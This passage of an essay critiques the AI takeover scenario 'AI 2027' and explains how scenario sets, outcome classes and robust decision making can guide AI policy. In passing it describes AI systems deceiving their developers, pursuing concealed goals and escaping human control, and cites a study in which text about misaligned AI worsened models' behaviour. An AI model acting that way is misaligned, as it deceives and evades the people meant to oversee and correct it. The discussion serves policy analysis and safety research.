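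I think Huang and Dai are right about the story but overstate how much a forecast can avoid this. If the authors expect companies to replace workers quickly, an accurate forecast has to include it. But they could have marked the moments when someone could have acted differently, such as when OpenBrain could have protected Agent-2 better or kept its AI systems reasoning in English. *AI 2027* lets readers choose only once, in October 2027, when most of the good options are gone. Dai suggested a version in which readers could change the decisions and see what followed. But she thought the story might still be better than a prediction market, which gives a probability without explaining how the event would happen.

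Research on frightening messages also supports Huang's advice. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined results from 248 samples and found that such messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 standard deviations on average. The messages worked better when they included steps people could take. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear made people do the opposite of what was recommended, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that frightening stories usually cause paralysis. But many of these studies were about personal risks like smoking, which people can reduce by themselves, while a reader of *AI 2027* can't make OpenBrain slow down.

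A reader who doesn't feel hopeless may still do nothing. When Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast Interesting Times, he said the report had given him about two hours of dark thoughts. Then he had to think about tariffs, the new pope and his children, and he set it aside.

### Charts and credentials

*AI 2027* looks authoritative. Its charts change as the reader scrolls, and *Introducing AI 2027* mentions Kokotajlo's earlier predictions and Lifland's first place in a RAND forecasting initiative. Huang complains that the research and credentials encourage readers to take the scenario seriously, but when someone challenges it, the authors say that anything could happen. She particularly dislikes a graph in one supplement that shows a single line, although the authors say their uncertainty about it is very large. She asks why they chose that line if almost any other would fit.

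A forecaster can be very uncertain and still have a best guess, so it isn't dishonest to draw that guess as a single line on a graph. But if the graph leaves out the range of uncertainty, readers can't tell how widely the forecaster thinks the outcome could vary.

Whether charts persuade people just by looking scientific is less clear. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported in 2014 that 97 percent of people believed a drug worked when its description came with a simple chart, compared with 68 percent of those who saw only the text. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen tried to replicate this result in 2018, in four experiments with 623 people. Adding a chart made the text no more persuasive, and sometimes less, but seemed to help people understand the text slightly better.

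The credentials are evidence of forecasting skill, but mainly for the kind of prediction that earned them. They are weaker evidence if the authors explain away later mistakes, as Dai worried they would. She expected that if an event predicted for November 2025 didn't happen, they would answer that the general trend still held. They have since published their misses and quantified how far the world is behind the story, which is better than she expected. But they still decide whether a late event counts as a wrong prediction or a delay.

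### Could the story help to cause what it describes?

In a footnote quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, *AI 2027* denies any wish to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses hope that the events it describes don't happen. It could still make those events more likely by accident.

A scenario story can make a race more likely by making rivals more afraid of each other. Suppose two governments would both prefer to develop AI slowly. For each of them, both going slowly is worth 10, going slowly alone is worth 0, and racing is worth 6 whatever the other does. Each should then go slowly only if it thinks the chance that the other will too is above 60 percent. If a story about a Chinese race for superintelligence lowers an American official's estimate of that chance from 65 to 55 percent, she will decide to race. Chinese officials who see this will race as well, and her new estimate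 will look justified.

The same story could have the opposite effect. In the race ending, both countries lose everything to misaligned AI. If this convinces the official that racing is worth only 3, she should go slowly as long as the chance that China will do the same is above 30 percent, and 55 percent is well above that. The numbers are invented, but they show why the effect of *AI 2027* depends on which lesson people remember. In his answer to Douthat, Vance talked about what would happen if China didn't pause, but he didn't say that winning the race might also be a disaster.

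The show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* list *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* as scenarios that "hyperstition the race", meaning they help create it by describing it. This is plausible but hard to test, because the United States and China were already competing over AI, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the stories.

AI companies might also use the scenario for their own purposes. Marcus called it practically marketing material for companies like OpenAI, which want investors to believe that artificial general intelligence is close. Kokotajlo expects companies to put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors and to cite China, or less careful competitors, as a reason to cut corners on safety, and he said this "does keep me up at night a bit".

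His defence is that the companies would find another excuse without *AI 2027*, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading. He compares silence to riding a bus towards a cliff and telling the passengers not to mention it in case the driver accelerates. Huang thinks he underrates his own influence. The first part of the defence is reasonable for companies that have already decided to go fast. It works less well for undecided officials and investors, who are among the people he hopes to influence.

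People sometimes act on forecasts in ways that change the result. Dai mentions the theory that Hillary Clinton lost in 2016 partly because forecasts made her supporters too confident to vote. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested the general idea in a 2020 study. People were more certain who would win when they saw a candidate's probability of winning than when they saw the expected share of the vote. In a voting game played for money, lopsided probabilities made people less likely to vote. Such a forecast can help prevent the outcome it predicts, which is what Kokotajlo hopes *AI 2027* will do.

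The story may also end up in the training data of AI systems, since companies train language models on text from the internet. Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo whether models trained on *AI 2027* might come to believe that taking over is what AIs do. He answered that a company should remove such stories from its training data, but that nobody should trust an AI whose good behaviour depended on their removal.

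There is now some evidence of this danger. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 percent to 9 percent, and the difference shrank but didn't disappear after further training. This supports taking such text seriously when choosing training data, but it doesn't show that *AI 2027* matters much by itself, because training data would still include decades of other stories about machines turning on people.

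### Do warnings and second endings work?

*AI 2027* includes footnotes, a notice that the slowdown ending isn't a recommendation, and a second ending, all meant to prevent misunderstandings. Nobody seems to have tested how these affected readers, but experiments with other stories give some idea.

In 2006 Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio had students read fiction containing factual errors, then gave them a general knowledge test. Students gave some of the errors as answers, and warning them beforehand that the stories might contain mistakes didn't reduce this. They learned fewer errors, though still some, when asked to press a key each time they noticed one. The result suggests that one notice at the start of a long scenario will achieve little, although believing a false fact isn't the same as overestimating the chance of an AI takeover. Readers may do better if prompted to question individual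 claims as they read. Footnotes could do this, but only for people who open them, and Huang complained that the scenario's authors had buried their hope of being wrong in one.

There is better evidence for including a second ending. Lifland told AXRP that the team members did so partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. In 1995 Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people who explain why one outcome might happen tend to think it more likely. Explaining a second, plausible outcome as well reduced this bias. Their participants came up with their own explanations, though, whereas readers of *AI 2027* are given both endings.

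The two endings of *AI 2027* also share everything up to October 2027, including the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by September. Reading both might make someone less sure that AI will take over, but it gives them no reason to doubt the date, which so many people took too literally. A branch like Yitzi's, where a market crash and a conflict over Taiwan hold AI back for years, would give them more reason to doubt it, but that branch isn't on the *AI 2027* website, so readers would have to know to look elsewhere.

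## How can scenarios guide decisions without becoming a single forecast?

Readers who want a competing scenario to *AI 2027* have to find one themselves. Scenario planners try to save readers that work by writing a scenario set, which is a group of contrasting scenarios that people can use to test the same plan. If a plan works only in the future its author expected, the other scenarios should show where it fails.

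Herman Kahn developed the scenario method in the 1950s while working on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation. Nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so he wrote out how one might begin and what each government might do next. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell used scenarios to make managers think about a sharp rise in the oil price, shortly before the 1973 shock. Shell's success helped make the method popular in business, but it is weak evidence that scenarios work, because companies whose scenarios missed the next crisis had little reason to advertise them.

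### How planners build a set

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of scenarios for officials in every department. The office made the first version in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties about AI that seemed both important and hard to predict, and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

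For the June 2026 version, the office rewrote all the narratives and split one uncertainty in two, so that a narrative could include widespread AI use without many job losses. The six uncertainties are now capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each narrative gets a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

| Narrative | What AI can do by 2030 | What else happens |
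|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, contained job losses, most harms kept in check |
| Open Frontier | The same | Many companies and countries compete, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Humans stay involved in most work, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | The same | AI displaces many office workers, and most profits go abroad |
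| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI systems with concealed goals |

Even the slow narratives involve a lot of change. In Slow Burn, which scores lowest on capability, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

The office left every British policy response out of the narratives so that officials could test their own. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, explains why this matters. Suppose a set of climate scenarios contains no high-emission futures because its writers assumed strict cuts. If an official then uses the set to argue that strict cuts are unnecessary, her argument depends on the cuts she is rejecting. In the same way, a story in which strong inspections keep AI safe can't show that inspections are unnecessary.

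A scenario can include other people's decisions as outside events if the person using it has no influence over them. A British official, for example, can treat an American arms race with China as something that might happen. An American official would need to take the decision to race out of Take-Off before using it, because that decision is partly up to her government.

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They differ mainly in whether AI-automated research makes progress fast and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario starts in 2025 and later splits into two endings, whereas the British narratives mostly describe the world in 2030.

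In Plateau, for example, a company called FrontierAI stakes everything on a 2027 training run five times larger than any before it. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, investors pull out, and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival soon publishes a similar model with safeguards against misuse. A research group breaks the safeguards in December, and criminals start hacking on a huge scale. The two futures separate at the result of the training run, so a planner can ask what she would want in place by then.

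The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The British office adjusted in the opposite direction by adding the Augmented Growth scenario to balance risks with opportunities. Because teams choose scenarios partly for reasons other than likelihood, the share that end badly doesn't show how likely a bad ending is.

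The sets are also less independent of *AI 2027* than they look. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, among other experts, and used the computing forecasts from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own. If its Take-off scenario resembles theirs, the resemblance is not independent support for either.

Sets of scenarios also go out of date. The centre finished its scenarios in April 2025, and in one of them, Plateau, AI progress has flattened by late 2026. The Government Office for Science, writing a year later, cites METR's finding that by February 2026 AI could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours. In both of the Office's slow narratives, progress slows only after 2028.

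### The climate scientists' quarrel over probabilities

Neither organisation says how likely its scenarios are. The British office put likelihoods outside the scope of its report, and the centre considered adding them but decided not to. Climate scientists have argued about this choice since 2000, when the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate change, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse-gas emissions without probabilities. The scenarios came from four "storylines" about population, technology and politics, and the panel called them all equally valid.

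The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people trying to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the scenarios, replied with Grubler two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely.

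Six years later, the IPCC (2007) still reported both positions. Those who agreed with Schneider argued that if experts don't give probabilities, decision-makers will make up their own, without any of the techniques that help control bias. Others thought that climate change involved "deep uncertainty", meaning that people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, so experts' probabilities might misrepresent how little anyone knows.

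In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith raised a different objection to the storylines. They argued that detailed scenarios without probabilities often make people overconfident, though they are meant to widen people's view of the future. The detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. They wanted projections designed around what a particular decision-maker needed to know. Morgan later pointed out that hardly anyone used most of the detail in the IPCC's storylines. Most climate modellers needed only a few plausible emissions paths.

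In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) defended a different kind of storyline, a physically consistent course of past or future events to which nobody assigns a probability in advance. A planner can pick an event, such as a severe storm, and ask what would follow if it happened in a warmer climate. She can also start from something she wants to protect and work backwards to the events that would destroy it. In *Varieties of approaches to constructing Physical Climate Storylines*, Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues (2024) write that climate researchers increasingly recognise the approach.

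Such storylines led New York to make cheap preparations for flooding, but not to pay for expensive defences. From 1995 onwards, studies simulated hypothetical storms and warned that floods could fill the city's subway. The city still opened a new station at South Ferry in 2009, costing about $550 million, without substantial flood defences. Hurricane Sandy flooded it in 2012, and it took five years to reopen. But because the transit authority had read the warnings, it removed electrical signal equipment from the tunnels before the storm. Shepherd and colleagues think this helped most of the subway restart within about a week, when it might have taken a month.

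Applied to AI, Schneider's argument would support asking forecasters for the probability of a takeoff before 2035, because a minister who isn't given a number may use the date in the title of *AI 2027* instead. Grubler and Nakicenovic could answer that forecasters don't agree. The research group Convergence Analysis cites a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without reaching agreement. Morgan and Keith would advise leaving out story details like the whistleblower and the committee vote, and estimating something an official can use, such as the number of months between the first signs of danger and the point of no return.

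A storyline in Shepherd's sense might start with the discovery that a widely used AI system has been deceiving its developer. An official can then ask who could order the company to switch it off, and which hospitals would stop working if it did. She can find gaps in her plans without estimating how likely the discovery is, but she will need some idea of its likelihood before she spends a lot of money on filling them. Climate scientists can also check their storylines against physical laws, such as the one that air can hold about 7 percent more moisture for each degree of warming. AI storylines lack this check, because no comparable law predicts how a frightened government will treat a company whose AI has lied to it.

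### What should the probabilities describe?

Assigning probabilities to classes of outcomes instead of individual storylines would resolve much of this disagreement. Grubler and Nakicenovic were right that ranking individual storylines is a poor use of experts' time, since none is likely to come true as written. But decisions depend on the probability of the whole class of outcomes, and Schneider was right that someone will estimate it, openly or not.

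The probabilities of outcome classes can be added up only if the classes don't overlap. The five British narratives are presented as overlapping, and the real future is expected to contain elements of each and could move from one into another. If AI progress slows until 2030 and then takes off, both Slow Burn and Take-Off have happened. An official who gives each of the five a 20 percent chance is therefore treating overlapping outcomes as if they were separate.

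She can build classes that don't overlap by asking a few questions with a fixed date, in a fixed order. For the end of 2035, they might be:

1. Has AI fully automated AI research? If not, the class is *slowdown*.
2. If it has, has a leading developer lost control of its AI, for a month or for good? If so, the class is *loss of control*.
3. If not, has anyone used AI for an attack that did enormous damage? If so, the class is *attack*. If not, it is *safe takeoff*.

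Every possible future falls into exactly one of these classes, so their probabilities must add up to 100 percent. The narratives can still show what life in a class could be like. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both depict a slowdown, but one is fairly calm and the other is full of cybercrime.

### Three policies and four outcome classes

Suppose a medium-sized country has little influence over how American and Chinese companies develop AI. Its policy changes how badly it suffers in each class but hardly affects which class comes about. It has three options. It can *adopt* AI in its hospitals, power grid and public offices as fast as possible. It can *prepare* by adopting AI more slowly, paying for inspectors and backups, and keeping enough trained staff to run essential services by hand. Or it can *restrict* AI by keeping it out of essential services and limiting it elsewhere.

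The table shows each policy's average loss across the futures in each class, using invented numbers. A policy's expected loss is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by the probability of its class.

| Policy | Slowdown (50%) | Safe takeoff (20%) | Attack (20%) | Loss of control (10%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 0 | 0 | 60 | 200 | 32 |
| Prepare | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 16.5 |
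| Restrict | 20 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 26 |

An official who plans for the most likely class of scenario will choose to adopt, since a slowdown has a 50 percent chance and adopting causes no loss in that case. Adopting is also best in a safe takeoff, so there is a 70 percent chance that her choice will look right afterwards. But adopting has the highest expected loss of the three options, almost twice that of preparing, because in the other 30 percent of futures the country has handed its essential services to systems that attackers can exploit or that nobody controls.

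A frightening story can lead to the same mistake. An official who has just read the race ending of *AI 2027* may plan only for loss of control, the case in which restricting does best. But restricting has an expected loss of 26, and preparing would have been better in seven futures out of ten.

Now suppose her advisers disagree about the probabilities. An optimist gives the four classes 67, 27, 4 and 2 percent, in the order of the table. A pessimist gives them 18, 7, 50 and 25 percent.

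| Policy | Expected loss for the optimist | With the original probabilities | For the pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 6.4 | 32 | 80 |
| Prepare | 8.5 | 16.5 | 31.6 |
| Restrict | 25.8 | 26 | 26.4 |

Each adviser recommends a different policy, and they could take longer to agree than the takeoff lasts. But they disagree much less about preparing than about adopting or restricting. The optimist thinks preparing loses about 2 points more than the best policy, and the pessimist thinks it loses about 5 more. By comparison, the country loses 54 points more than necessary if it adopts and the pessimist is right, and 19 more if it restricts and the optimist is right.

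### Robust decision making

Researchers have turned this kind of comparison into a method called robust decision making, which looks for policies that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, contrast it with "predict-then-act", in which experts agree on the probabilities and officials then pick the policy with the best expected result. Predict-then-act suits well-understood problems, but for climate change, Lempert and colleagues recommend starting with the available policies and asking what would make each of them fail.

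One method uses a computer to generate thousands of possible futures by varying the assumptions in a model. To test a policy, an analyst sorts these futures by whether the policy did well or badly, then looks for what the bad ones have in common, rather than reporting the probability of each result as a forecaster would. If most of the failures have the same cause, a cheap extra measure might prevent them. If it can't, officials at least know which danger they are accepting.

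Analysts consider probabilities last. In one climate study that Lempert and colleagues describe, the analysts found a strategy for cutting emissions that did well under most assumptions. They then worked out how likely severe climate damage and large climate swings would have to be for another strategy to do better. Officials could disagree about the exact probabilities and still agree that they were too low to favor the other strategy.

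The same calculation works for the three AI policies. Suppose we vary the combined probability of the two dangerous classes, attack and loss of control, while keeping attack twice as likely as loss of control and the two safer classes in their original proportions. Adopting is best below about 9 percent, restricting is best above about 59 percent, and preparing is best in between. Someone who puts the danger at 15 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent should both prepare, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

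This range depends on the losses, which people can also dispute. Suppose the manual controls and backups hardly help against an AI that nobody controls, so the loss from preparing is 190 in the loss-of-control class instead of 80. The expected loss from preparing, with the original probabilities, rises to 27.5, and restricting becomes the better choice. Preparing is then best only between about 18 and 28 percent. The country should therefore find out whether its backups would work, perhaps by running a hospital for a day without AI, before it pays for another round of forecasts.

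Robust decision making also differs from planning for the worst case. The largest possible loss is 200 for adopting, 80 for preparing and 60 for restricting, so an official who looks only at the worst case will restrict AI even if the chance of losing control is one in a million. Robust decision making doesn't require her to ignore that chance or to base the whole decision on it.

If none of this country's three policies can affect whether humanity goes extinct, extinction adds the same amount to the loss for each, and their ranking doesn't change. Some people would object that no finite loss is large enough if losing control means extinction. That objection matters much more for the United States or China, whose policies could change the probability of extinction. Each of their policies would need its own set of probabilities for the four classes.

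Lempert and his colleagues don't claim to have removed subjective judgment, since analysts still choose the models, the range of assumptions and the policies to compare. Critics should ask which plausible alternatives they left out. Relying on judgment is a bigger problem for AI than for climate, because nobody has a reliable model of how governments and companies would behave during a takeoff. Analysts could run a bad model ten thousand times and miss the same danger each time.

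### The pull of the middle

People who read a set of scenarios may treat the middle one as the forecast. The British set makes this easy by grouping its narratives by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. "Continued" sounds like the natural assumption, and the extremes on either side can make it look moderate and safe.

The middle of a set of scenarios can be the least likely part. Suppose there is a 45 percent chance that AI gets stuck before it can automate its own research, a 45 percent chance that it passes that point and improves very quickly, and a 10 percent chance of steady progress in between. A government that plans for steady progress will probably be wrong, and averaging the two likely futures would lead it to the same mistake. Climate scientists have a similar problem when they average their models. Shepherd and colleagues note that storm tracks respond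 differently to warming in different models, and the average can be a blurred pattern that no model produced.

Authors can reduce the temptation to pick the middle scenario by not arranging scenarios along a single line. Transformation Economy, for example, is in the middle for capability but close to the extreme for job losses. The Centre for Future Generations gives each scenario two endings, which may also help, since a reader who picks Plateau still has to consider both a bright winter and a wave of cyberattacks. An even number of scenarios has no middle, but readers could still settle on whichever seems least extreme. Publishing probabilities for the outcome classes would address the problem more directly, because readers could see how likely the middle is.

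### Futures that the set leaves out

A handful of scenarios can cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each make 15,625 combinations, and the British office describes five of them. Convergence Analysis discusses a study that used 14 factors, which can combine in 15,116,544 ways. The study surveyed experts and used a computer to group their answers into four scenarios. If the experts are wrong about AI, all four scenarios may miss what happens.

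Another study had 486 combinations of factors, so it tested European competition law against one factor at a time. This keeps the work manageable but can hide how two factors interact. For example, a person who looks at timing alone might prefer advanced AI to arrive in 20 years instead of five, but if alignment turned out to be easy, she might want the benefits sooner.

A set only needs to include the futures that would change the decision, though. If a thousand combinations favour the same policy, one can represent them all, but a single missing future matters a great deal if it would reverse the choice. By this standard, the British set has a noticeable gap. In its only takeoff narrative, AI systems have concealed goals and safety comes second to winning a race. An official can't use the set to compare that future with one in which AI improves just as fast but does what its developers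 intended, although she might want very different policies for the two.

She can look for such gaps by writing the most believable future she can in which her favourite policy fails. If that policy is preparation, the trained staff might leave because they have nothing to do for years, or an attack might hit the backups first. Scenario scrutiny involves writing one plausible story in which a policy works, and this exercise extends it to stories in which the policy fails.

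### How to read or commission a takeoff story

Someone who reads a takeoff story because she has a decision to make can go through it in this order:

1. Before reading, write down the decision, the options, and rough probabilities for a few outcome classes that don't overlap.
2. Find out whether the author offers the story as a forecast, an illustration, a warning or a recommendation.
3. Put the ending in one of the classes, and mark the load-bearing steps that lead to it.
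4. Take out any choices that are hers or her organisation's to make, and ask how the story would change with each of her options.
5. Read or sketch at least one story from every other class in which she might want a different policy.
6. Work out how likely the dangerous classes would have to be for her to change her mind, and check whether her estimate is anywhere near that point.
7. Choose some early signs that would distinguish the classes, and a date to look at them again.

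If her estimate is far from the point where her decision would change, she can stop arguing about the exact number. If it is close, she should spend more time on the probabilities, or look for an option that takes few resources and keeps the others open.

An organisation that commissions a story should tell the writers which decision it faces and ask for one story for each class of futures that might call for a different policy. Different people should write the stories, since a single team may build the same assumption about companies or governments into all of them. A separate group should estimate the probability of each class without reading the stories, so that the quality of the writing doesn't affect the estimates. The organisation should also pay someone to write a story in which its preferred policy fails, and read it before deciding.
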